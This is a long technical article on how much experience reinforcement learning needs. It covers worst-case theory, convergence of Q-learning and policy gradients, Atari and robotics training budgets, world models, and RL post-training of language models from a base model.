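Weisz and colleagues study the case where the first of these assumptions is only approximately true. If d features represent every policy's values to within an error of e, an algorithm can find a policy whose loss is of order √d · e with polynomially many queries, but reducing the loss to order e takes exponentially many. With 10,000 features and an error of 0.01, the guarantee for polynomially many queries allows a loss of about 1, a hundred times the error in the features.

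A neural network's output is usually a weighted sum of features computed by its last hidden layer, so the linear results are relevant to it. Even if training produced perfect features for the best policy, learning the weights could still be exponentially hard. In practice, the features change during training and nobody knows how accurate they are, so the positive theorems are difficult to apply to the trained network.

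### Are ordinary tasks as hard as the worst case?

Deep reinforcement learning often works, so many tasks must be much easier than those used to prove the lower bounds. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for the property that makes them easier. They took 155 deterministic tasks from common benchmarks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from procedurally generated games and 33 small grid worlds. For each task, they enumerated every state, up to tens of millions, so that they could calculate the exact value of any policy. They cut some episodes short to make this possible, and the horizons ranged from 10 to 200 steps.

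The team then ran two standard algorithms for five million steps on each of the 155 tasks. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) found an optimal policy in 95 of them, and DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, found one in 117.

A task has this property if an optimal policy is to always choose the action with the highest average return when it is followed by completely random actions until the end of the episode. This was true of 104 of the tasks, including 80 of the 95 that PPO solved and 24 of the 60 that it failed to solve.

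The effective horizon extends this idea to tasks that also need some planning. (Theorists often use the same name for 1/(1 − γ), which is a different quantity.) It is defined using an algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions from its current state, follows each sequence with random play, and repeats this m times to average out the noise. The algorithm then takes the first action of the best sequence and repeats the process from the next state. Over an episode of T steps, it uses T²Aᵏm samples, or T²A^(k + log m) with the logarithm in base A. The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log m at which the algorithm has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy.

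The effective horizon is about as long as the episode if only one sequence of actions earns any reward, as in the combination lock. If every good action earns an immediate reward, the effective horizon hardly grows with the length of the episode. It also stays short if those same rewards all arrive at the end, because random play still reaches them and the average reward still differs between actions.

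For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The general worst-case bound for a task with three actions and 50 steps is about 10²⁵ samples. The effective-horizon bound is about 180 million samples, and the two deep learning algorithms each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several bounds with the number of steps PPO actually took. The error factor in the table is the typical ratio between the bound and the actual number, with the larger divided by the smaller.

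| Bound | Rank correlation with PPO | Median error factor | Correct predictions of whether PPO succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Time for random play to try everything | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| States × actions × steps | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Steps ahead that matter, ignoring later rewards | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

Guessing that PPO always succeeds would be right 61 per cent of the time, and the worst-case bound barely improves on that. The effective horizon ranks the tasks for PPO about as well as DQN's results do. The 86 per cent figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the cut-off between success and failure that gave the best score.

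It was less good at predicting the effect of changes to a task. When the team added intermediate rewards to the grid worlds, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in samples was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The bound that ignores later rewards had a lower correlation for PPO (0.20) but a higher one for DQN (0.70).

The deterministic setting limits how widely these results apply. A learner can solve a deterministic task with a fixed start by memorising one sequence of actions, without generalising to unseen states, and the effective horizon does not measure generalisation. It is also hard to use in advance, because calculating it exactly requires the full table of states, which is enough to compute the optimal policy directly. The effective horizon is still the best supported of the explanations Laidlaw and colleagues tested for why worst-case theory is so pessimistic about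 games.

### When Q-learning converges

A different set of theorems concerns whether an algorithm settles on the right answer at all. After each step, Q-learning updates its estimate for the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and α is the step size. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates in a table converge to the true optimal values with probability 1, given bounded rewards and two main conditions. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes for each entry must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. If the step sizes shrink too fast, the estimates stop before reaching the true values, and if they don't shrink at all, random outcomes keep changing the estimates.

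The step size 1/n, where n counts the updates to that entry, meets the condition, but convergence can be very slow. Suppose a single state has one action, which gives a fixed reward and leads back to the same state. Each update multiplies the error by 1 − (1 − γ)/n, so after n updates the remaining fraction is about n^−(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, halving the initial error takes around 10³⁰ updates. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees convergence only in the limit. Better step sizes avoid the problem, and *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL as an Application* credits Kearns and Singh with showing in 1999 that Q-learning can reach a given accuracy with polynomially many samples from a simulator.

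A small example shows how Q-learning can diverge once an approximation replaces the table. Suppose one weight w sets the estimated values of two states, w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. State 1 always leads to state 2, the episode then ends, and every reward is 0. The true values are both 0, so w = 0 is exactly right. Now suppose the learner trains only on the move out of state 1. The update is

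w ← w + α(0 + γ · 2w − w) = w [1 + α(2γ − 1)].

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098. If w starts at 1, it reaches about 11,500 after a hundred updates. Raising the estimate for state 1 also raises the estimate for state 2, which the update uses as the target for state 1.

Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data together cause this, and removing any one of them stops it. Without function approximation, each state would have its own entry, and changing one would not affect the other. Without bootstrapping, which means using one estimate as the target for another, the learner would train on the actual return of 0 and w would shrink. Without off-policy data, the learner would also train on the end of each episode, where the update multiplies w by 0.6, so w would fall by about a third per episode. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published an example of this type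 in the 1990s, and Baird published another in 1995.

DQN uses all three ingredients and still solved 117 of the 155 benchmark tasks, so an algorithm that can diverge won't necessarily do so. But nobody can infer convergence from the algorithm alone, so an engineer has to check each run. Even if a run settles down, that shows only that its estimates roughly agree with one another on the data it used.

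### Policy gradients converge, sometimes very slowly

The guarantees for policy-gradient methods are better in one respect. Agarwal and colleagues proved that when the policy is a table with one logit for each action in each state, following the exact gradient eventually reaches the best policy, not merely a local optimum. Mei and colleagues showed that the number of updates needed to get within ε of the best policy's expected return grows only as 1/ε. But their bound also contains a task-dependent constant that grows as 1/p², where p is the smallest probability that the policy ever gives to a best action during training.

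In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved that this constant can be enormous. They constructed a task with at most three actions per state and gave the algorithm every advantage. The policy starts by choosing uniformly, training starts from all states equally, and the gradient is exact, so the sampling noise of the previous section plays no part. The number of updates needed to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 is still at least about

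|S|^(2^(c/(1 − γ))),

where |S| is the number of states and c is a constant. This is an exponential inside an exponent.

The delay grows along the chain of states in this task. While the values of nearby states are still wrong, the gradient in a given state pushes the probability of the right action towards zero. The gradient reverses once those values are correct. But as in the earlier one-step example, the update to an action's logit is proportional to the action's probability, so an action whose probability has fallen to one in a million recovers extremely slowly. Li and colleagues show that the time each main state takes is at least roughly the time taken by the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If the first pair of states took 1,000 updates, the second would take at least about 32,000, the third 5.6 million and the fourth 13 billion.

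As with the other lower bounds, the hard case is unusual. The proof needs a number of states proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is more than a billion times an unstated constant when γ = 0.97. A known remedy is the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update so that an action's low probability does not slow its learning. It needs only about 1/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the success of PPO, a related method. However, the fast rate also assumes exact gradients and a tabular policy, and PPO on a neural network has neither.

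Slow convergence makes it hard to judge a finished network from its learning curve. On the chain, the gradient is close to zero both in states where the policy is already optimal and in states where the best action has become very rare. The learning curve is nearly flat in both cases, so a run that has stopped improving may have reached the best policy or may need much more training to improve further.

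## How much experience do systems use in practice, and what reduces it?

Worst-case bounds are a poor guide to how long a particular training run will take, so this section looks at how much experience real runs have used. The longest series of records comes from Atari video games, which became a standard test after DQN learned to play dozens of them in 2015. The table lists landmark training budgets from that period, not current ones. Playing time assumes 60 frames a second, the games' normal speed.

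| System | Frames per game | Playing time | What the budget covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 39 days | Whole run, still below the human median |
| Distributional DQN (2017) | 70 million | 14 days | Training up to the human median |
| Rainbow (2017) | 18 million | 83 hours | Training up to the human median |
| Ape-X (2018) | 22.8 billion | 12 years | Whole run |
| R2D2 (2018) | 37.5 billion | 20 years | Whole run |
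| MuZero (2019) | 20 billion | 11 years | Whole run |
| Largest budget by 2020 | 90 billion | 48 years | Whole run |

To compare games, researchers rescale each score so that random play gets 0 and an average human player gets 1:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random).

If random play earns 200 points, a person 1,200 and the agent 700, the agent's normalised score is 0.5. An agent reaches the human median when the median of its normalised scores over 57 games is 1. Irpan took the figures for Rainbow and its predecessors from the Rainbow paper, and notes that most people learn an Atari game within a few minutes.

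The figures for the larger budgets come from *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021). (The paper gives DQN's playing time as 38.6 hours, but 200 million frames at normal speed last 38.6 days.) Fast simulators made such budgets feasible. DQN trained for 9.5 days, while MuZero processed a hundred times as many frames in 12 hours on tens of specialised chips. The best median score doubled about every 12 months when researchers could use any number of frames, and about every 23 months when they kept to 200 million. Dorner therefore attributes roughly half of the progress to more samples.

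These figures also leave out the experience that developers use before the final run. OpenAI Five played the team strategy game Dota 2, and its developers kept changing the network during the original training. When they repeated the training with the final design, it took less than a third as long.

### How fast sample efficiency improved

Dorner also measured how quickly sample efficiency improved. He fixed a target, such as DQN's median score, and read from published learning curves how many frames each later algorithm needed to reach it. He then fitted an exponential curve to the lowest number achieved by each publication date. With DQN's score as the target, sample efficiency doubled about every 11 months. For higher targets, the doubling time rose to as much as 18 months. On simulated robot control, it was 5 to 24 months when the network received exact positions and speeds, and 4 to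 9 months when it received images.

Dorner warns against extending these curves. On one simulated walking task, the trend implied that a single sample would be enough within six and a half years. Tuning also accounts for some of the gain. Later researchers made Rainbow, an algorithm from 2017, more than ten times as efficient when training samples were limited by changing its settings, mainly so that it learned more often from stored steps.

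### Atari in two hours

The Atari 100K benchmark compares the scores agents reach with 100,000 steps of experience in each of 26 games. A step usually lasts four frames, so this is slightly less than two hours of play per game, or about one forty-fifth of what Rainbow needed to reach the human median on the full set of games.

*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes the 26 games as not requiring advanced exploration or memory. A good result on them is therefore weak evidence that a system would do well on tasks like the combination lock, where the hard part is finding any reward.

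Most methods that do well on this benchmark are off-policy. They keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Raising the replay ratio, which is the number of updates per step of play, reduces the experience needed but takes more compute. DQN's ratio is 0.25, or one update for every four steps. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), a 2023 descendant of DQN with a much larger network, performs best at a ratio of 8, which is 32 times as many updates from the same experience.

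Training a network many times on a small early collection of steps can make it fit that collection too closely. To counter this, BBF periodically resets some of the network's layers to fresh values and retrains them from the buffer, which requires more updates but no additional play.

Another method is to train on what happens after each step as well as on rewards, which may be rare. A self-predictive loss trains the network to predict its own internal representation of future frames, so its features start to capture how the game works before many rewards have arrived. BBF includes such a loss, while some other methods predict the next observation itself.

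Both kinds of prediction take extra compute, and they can bias the features towards whatever dominates the prediction error. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NASDAQ*, found this bias in an older method that predicts a simulated robot's next readings. Quantities with a large numerical range produced most of the error, so training did little to improve predictions of the others. On a task where a simulated dog has to run, the older method scored 66 and a self-predictive rival scored 300. To fix this, the team rescaled every reading to a similar range. They tested their full method on 87 tasks and report that it matched or beat leading rivals with much less training time.

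### Five networks against one large one

An ensemble method trains several networks and averages their value estimates. If the errors of five networks were independent, their average would have a fifth of the variance of a single estimate. Averaging also reduces Q-learning's overestimates, because each network's error is divided by five in the average.

In practice the networks' errors are not independent, because the networks learn from similar data. Feigenbaum and colleagues built MeanQ-BBF, an ensemble of five BBF networks, and gave each network its own replay buffer to keep the errors as independent as possible. They compared it with ordinary BBF and with a single BBF network enlarged to about the same total size, training each agent five times on every game. They scored the agents by the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the normalised scores from all games and runs.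 This prevents a few games in which agents score far above people from dominating the result.

| Agent | Parameters | Interquartile mean | Compute, relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| Enlarged BBF | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.0 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.1 |

Making one network five times as large lowered the score, probably through overfitting, but dividing the same number of parameters among five networks raised it. The ensemble's compute grows faster than its size because each network's training targets use the estimates of all five, so the ensemble needs 25 evaluations for every one that BBF needs.

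MeanQ-BBF improved only modestly on BBF, scoring higher in 15 of the 26 games. To save compute, all three agents ran at a replay ratio of 2, which is below BBF's best setting. Plain BBF at a ratio of 8 would make four times as many updates, but would probably still use less compute than the ensemble. Without that comparison, it isn't clear whether the ensemble or a higher replay ratio is the better use of extra compute.

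### Practising inside a learned model

A world model is a network that predicts what the environment will do next. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training loop. The agent plays with its current policy and stores what happens. The world model trains on the stored data, the policy trains on episodes that the world model generates, and the loop repeats with the improved policy. The policy can train on millions of generated steps while the agent plays only 100,000 real ones.

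DreamerV3, a widely used agent of this type, has a mean normalised score of 0.97 on Atari 100K. This isn't comparable with the interquartile means above, because a few very high scores can raise a mean a lot. EfficientZero also learns a model but uses it to plan each move, by searching through possible sequences of actions and picking a promising one. Mete and colleagues note that search-based agents often outperform agents that only practise in generated episodes, but need more compute.

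World models can need a lot of compute even without search. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists how long several agents take to train on two hours of Atari play using one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. STORM takes 7 hours, DIAMOND, which generates every frame as a picture, takes 98, and IRIS takes 168. At DIAMOND's rate, five runs on each of the 26 games would take about 12,700 processor-hours. The paper's own agent, also called JEDI, predicts a compressed version of each frame and takes 38 hours per run. The paper reports the better of two training settings for each game, so each result required at least four hours of play, twice the benchmark's two.

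A world model can also stop an agent from exploring. If the corridor robot always delivers to the drop box, its model becomes accurate about the route there but may wrongly predict no reward at the desk, and the robot never collects the data that would correct this prediction. Mete and colleagues counter this by biasing the model towards transitions that lead to high rewards, a neural-network version of the optimism in Dann and Brunskill's algorithm. This raised DreamerV3's mean score from 0.97 to 1.53. In two games that need a lot of exploration, its return nearly doubled after 40 million steps on Private Eye, but its final score on Montezuma's Revenge did not change.

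In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) used five agents to test whether a strong score means that an agent has learned an accurate simulator of its game. After training each agent normally, they froze its world model and trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it. They then ran both policies in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21.

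| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In Pong episodes generated by the frozen models, the ball sometimes vanished or reversed direction for no reason. Lu and colleagues repeated the test with four of the agents on all 26 games, and the new policies did worse in 22 to 26 of them, depending on the agent. The only exact ties were in Freeway and Private Eye, where the tied policies had made almost no progress. Each agent had only one training run, but the drops in Pong were large for all five.

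Lu and colleagues suggest that during normal training the model only has to be useful near the current policy, because new real data keeps correcting it. When they froze the models partway through training and let the policies continue, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse but Simulus did not, so this is only part of the explanation. Another part may be that the ball occupies very few pixels, so it contributes little to the prediction error. Giving the ball extra weight in training improved the new policies by about 6 to 12 points for four of the five models, but none came near a perfect score. An engineer who wants to test new policies in a learned model therefore has to check the model itself, even if the agent that produced it plays well.

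### Rankings can change with the budget

The best method for two hours of data may not be the best for two thousand. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, proves that rankings can reverse for learners with linear features. The proof uses an earlier result that regret after K episodes grows roughly as

d√K + √d · I · K,

multiplied by the number of steps in an episode. Here d is the number of features and I measures how far the features fall short of representing the values exactly. A larger model has a larger d, which makes it slower to learn, but it can have a smaller I, which limits how much it goes on losing.

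For example, a small model might have d = 25 and I = 0.1, and a large one d = 100 and I = 0.01. After 10,000 episodes, the formula gives 7,500 for the small model and 11,000 for the large one. After a million episodes, it gives 525,000 and 200,000.

Korkmaz argues that researchers working on Atari 100K overlooked this possibility when they compared new methods with the algorithms that had done best on 200 million frames, which tend to have high capacity and to learn poorly from little data. In Korkmaz's experiments, the dueling network, a simpler design from 2016, did much better than those algorithms when data was limited. DrQ, a later method built on the dueling network, was reported to improve on its baseline by 82 per cent. However, one implementation of DrQ scored slightly higher than the dueling network itself, and another scored lower. Part of the apparent progress on the benchmark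 therefore came from weak baselines.

### Training robots in simulation

A robot's hardware limits how fast it can collect experience, whereas a simulator can run many copies of the task at once. Dorner cites a system that produced up to 2.4 million frames a second in a simulated three-dimensional world, for 25 dollars per billion frames. But a simulator's friction, masses and delays never match the real robot's exactly, and a policy may come to rely on the simulator's errors.

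Randomising the simulator's physics is a common remedy. Each training episode uses different values for the uncertain quantities, so the policy has to work over the whole range. If the real robot's values fall within that range, the policy has a good chance of working on it without further training.

The corridor robot shows how this can reduce performance. Suppose a fall carries a penalty of 5, and the designer knows only that the motor reverses either one command in ten or one in five. On tile 1, next to the stairs, driving on is worth about 0.33 on average at the lower fault rate and about −0.48 at the higher one, while stopping is worth 0. A policy trained equally on both rates, with no way to tell them apart, does best to stop there. If the real fault rate is one in ten, the robot misses deliveries that were worth attempting.

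The method therefore saves real samples by using simulated ones, but loses some performance. It also needs a simulator, and Dorner points out that calibrating one takes real data.

### Demonstrations and corrections on real robots

Contact between a plug and a socket, or the bending of a cable, is hard to simulate accurately, so some groups train directly on the robot and use human help to shorten training. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents one such system, HIL-SERL.

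An operator first steers the robot by remote control for about five minutes to collect examples of success and failure. These examples train a classifier that gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot begins to practise. When it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from, the operator takes over with a hand controller and steers it out. An off-policy algorithm draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's own experience.

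The demonstrations include successes, so the robot doesn't have to find its first reward by chance. The corrections show the robot how to recover from its own mistakes. The system also starts with an image-processing network already trained on photographs and uses a motor controller that keeps random exploration from damaging the equipment.

The table gives some of the results. The comparison is with imitation learning, which copies a similar amount of human data without using rewards.

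| Task | Hours of robot training | Imitation success | HIL-SERL success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |

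Every task except the timing belt took between 1 and 2.5 hours to learn. Imitation succeeded on 49.7 per cent of attempts on average and was slower, at 9.6 seconds per attempt against 5.4 for reinforcement learning. The Jenga robot learned from 30 demonstrations without corrections, because correcting its whipping motion partway through would have been impractical.

HIL-SERL uses human labour to reduce the number of samples it needs. Someone has to watch the robot throughout training, although they correct it less often as the policy improves. The operator also needs some skill. Luo and colleagues warn that long interventions that end in success make the value estimates too high, which can destabilise training.

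Recording demonstrations also takes time. In *Res-HIL* (2026), recording 100 demonstrations took about 30 minutes for putting a peg in a hole, 45 for inserting a vent and 60 for handling a cable. On tasks like these, collecting the demonstrations can take about as long as training the robot.

Other groups have had less consistent results with HIL-SERL. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), it succeeded on only 10 per cent of attempts at an assembly task after 140 minutes of training, while the paper's own method reached 62.5 per cent in 122 minutes. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, and the tasks differ from those of Luo and colleagues. Still, not every team should expect to reach 100 per cent within a few hours.

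Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the human corrections with automatic ones. Their system, AutoSERL, moves the robot's arm back to a nearby point if it strays more than 2 centimetres from the path of a single demonstration. If the arm gets stuck near the target, the system returns it to a safe position and replays part of the demonstration. The guidance stops permanently once the policy completes the task with fewer than ten interventions. Without that rule, performance on a drawer-opening task peaked and then declined.

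AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 attempts on each of the six test tasks. Training took from 8 minutes for inserting a plug to 45 minutes for opening the drawer. When the team ran HIL-SERL on the same tasks, it took between 6 and 70 minutes to reach the same result. An earlier system given 20 demonstrations but no corrections failed every attempt on four of the tasks after the same training time as AutoSERL. AutoSERL's policy also improved on the demonstration, learning to insert the plug in 54 steps instead of 99.

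These times depend heavily on how narrow the tasks were. The objects stayed in the same place throughout the main comparisons, and the arm could move at most 4 centimetres sideways from its starting position. In a separate test, the plug's starting position varied by up to 3 centimetres in each direction, and AutoSERL still learned more reliably than the earlier system. Although corrections were automatic, people still labelled the successes by hand.

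## Does starting from a pretrained language model remove the problem?

Because of demonstrations, the robots in the last section did not have to find their first reward by chance. A language model gets the same kind of help on a much larger scale. Before any reinforcement learning, developers train it to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text, including worked solutions and computer programs. The result is called the base model. An untrained network picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, but a base model might solve a school mathematics problem on one attempt in five.

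With pretraining, the learner doesn't have to search for a first reward on tasks that the base model sometimes completes. But each attempt still gives the learner very little information, and training may fail on tasks that the base model almost never completes.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Much of this training uses tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It samples G answers to the same question, gives each a reward r, and computes an advantage for answer i:

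Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, and it limits each change much as PPO does. GRPO uses the group's mean as the baseline, so it doesn't need a second network to estimate values.

Suppose the group has 16 answers and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and each wrong answer has −0.26. If all are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. How often this happens depends on the pass rate, which is the probability that the current policy succeeds in one attempt. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, about 85 per cent of groups contain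 only wrong answers.

### How much information a reward carries

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compares the two stages of training. He measures information in bits, where 1 bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, the text supplies the correct next token at every position. Identifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next. Ord therefore estimates that each token gives it about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning on a pass/fail task, the model has to write a whole answer to get one reward, which carries at most 1 bit. For a 10,000-token answer, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that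 long software tasks take about a million tokens per attempt, which would reduce the maximum to 0.000001 bits per token.

On these figures, pretraining provides 30,000 times as much information per token as the shorter attempts and 3 million times as much as the longer ones. In his summary, Ord says that reinforcement learning reduces the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

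The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that most rewards carry less than 1 bit. At a pass rate p, a pass/fail result carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A model that nearly always fails learns little from another failure. Showing it the correct answer instead provides −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model had assigned to that answer, so a less likely answer provides more information. The table compares the information from a failure and from the correct answer for a question with a one-token answer.

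| Pass rate | Pass/fail result | Correct answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.01 bits | 10 bits |

Patel argues from published scaling laws that each tenfold increase in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. If so, a model that started at one success in 100,000 would use three-fifths of its compute just to reach a pass rate of 0.01. Noise makes these early stages even less efficient, as the one-step REINFORCE example showed.

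### What the bit count leaves out

These figures are upper limits, as Ord acknowledges, and a model may learn much less in either stage. Some bits are also more useful than others. Many of the bits in pretraining encode details such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, whereas a reward always concerns the task. Patel adds that even if the pretraining text contains instructions for a task, it rarely contains the reasoning a model would need to notice and correct its own mistakes.

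Partial credit can raise the limit on how much information a reward carries. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

One large training run suggests that the total number of bits matters little. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, which was 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. If each attempt had been 10,000 tokens long, this stage could have supplied only about a millionth as much information as pretraining did. Yet Khatri and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with some of the most important abilities of current models, including extended reasoning before an answer.

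A likely explanation is that choosing between existing behaviours takes very little information. Picking the best of a thousand strategies a model already has takes about 10 bits, but describing one it lacks could take thousands. The bit count is therefore a weak objection to reinforcement learning on tasks the base model can sometimes do, and a stronger one on tasks it can't. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning produces great depth in the tasks it covers but much less of the general improvement that came with larger pretraining runs.

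An episode also contains information besides the reward. A program that fails its tests may print an error message that identifies the faulty line. GRPO on a pass/fail reward doesn't train the model to predict such messages, just as REINFORCE ignored where each failed attempt on the combination lock ended. Patel makes the same point about entrepreneurs, who learn far more from a failed company than the fact that it failed.

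### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, show mathematically how the amount of training needed depends on the base model's chance of success. In their setting, every answer has N tokens from a vocabulary of size k, and each prompt has exactly one correct answer. The reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other.

The result uses three quantities. The base model gives the correct answer with probability α, and ε is the error that the trained model is allowed to keep. The margin γ measures how clearly the correct next token stands out from the alternatives, given the model's features and the correct tokens so far. For prompts on which the base model has a success probability of at least α, the number of answers that the learner has to check grows as

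(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Each term corresponds to one part of the algorithm. The learner first tries an answer from its current policy. If that answer is wrong, it samples from a mixture of the base model and random guesses until it finds the correct one or reaches a limit, which takes about 1/α attempts. The margin limits the number of mistakes to about 1/γ², so these searches take about 1/(αγ²) checks in total. The learner also needs about 1/(εγ²) prompts to reduce the error to ε, and it checks at least one answer to each.

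With γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 2 million checks for α = 0.01 and 10 billion for α = one in a million. If the base model guessed at random among 20-token answers from a vocabulary of 10, α would be 10⁻²⁰ and the formula would give 10²⁴ checks.

This exponential growth also limits how far training can reduce the overall error. Suppose a base model does well on 95 per cent of prompts and no better than chance on the rest. Training can bring the error close to 5 per cent with a reasonable number of checks, but going well below that can take a number exponential in N. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no learner with only the base model and a reward for the final answer can avoid this exponential growth.

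A better pretraining algorithm wouldn't remove the barrier either. In the worst case, if there are too few labelled examples to reach an error of ε by pretraining alone, every pretraining algorithm leaves the model at chance level on the hardest fraction ε of prompts. With enough examples, pretraining already gets close to that error, so reinforcement learning has little left to improve.

Process rewards avoid exponential growth in the number of checks. If a checker can confirm after each token that the answer is correct so far, the learner can try tokens one at a time and keep each correct one. The number of checks then grows at worst as (Nk + 1/ε)/γ², which is 3 million in the 20-token example instead of 10²⁴. The record-keeping learner on the combination lock had the same advantage, because it knew which step had ended each attempt.

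Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also ran a small simulation with answers of 128 tokens. The prompts fell into 32 clusters, and on four of them the base model's chance of a correct answer was below 10⁻¹². After 4,000 updates with rewards for the final answer alone, the model's chance on those four clusters was still about zero, but it rose with process rewards.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The learner trains only a final linear layer on fixed features, and one set of weights must separate the correct token from every other token at each step. In a real network, training also changes the features. The theorem also assumes a single correct answer, but most mathematics problems have many valid solutions, and a checker usually accepts any text that ends in the right number. A base model's chance of passing may therefore be far higher than its chance of writing any particular solution.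 The process-reward result also assumes a checker that never makes mistakes.

Evidence from a real model is suggestive but limited. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compared Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. Further training raised the chance of success across most of the range of difficulty, but neither model solved any of the hardest problems. However, they sampled only 64 answers to each problem, and a model with a 4 per cent chance of solving a problem would fail all 64 times about 7 per cent of the time.

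Under different assumptions, the difficulty lies in generating answers rather than checking them. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner is penalised for moving far from the base model. A known algorithm then needs only polynomially many rewards, even if the base model almost never gives a good answer. This is probably because even a bad answer helps to estimate the weights, while in the other theorem a wrong answer rules out almost nothing. But nobody knows how to run that algorithm efficiently, and Foster and colleagues prove that the number of answers a learner must generate still depends on how well the base model covers good ones.

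### Changing the starting probability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the effect of the base model's pass rate by changing it directly. Their two tasks were to produce a particular film quotation and to solve a single competition problem whose answer is 117. They trained some copies of each model on the target to make it more likely and others to avoid it, then applied reinforcement learning to these copies and to the unmodified models.

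The pass/fail reward gave credit only for the full quotation or the right answer. The alternative reward gave partial credit, which for the quotation depended on the number of single-character edits needed to turn the output into the target. For the mathematics problem, a second language model checked for five steps of the solution and gave larger rewards for later steps.

| Model and task | Pass rate before | After pass/fail reward | After partial credit |
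|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation: Qwen2-7B, unmodified | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Quotation: Qwen3-1.7B, unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation: Qwen2-1.5B, unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Quotation: Qwen2-1.5B, boosted | 8.0% | 92.5% | over 90% |
| Quotation: Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 0% | 0% | 0% |
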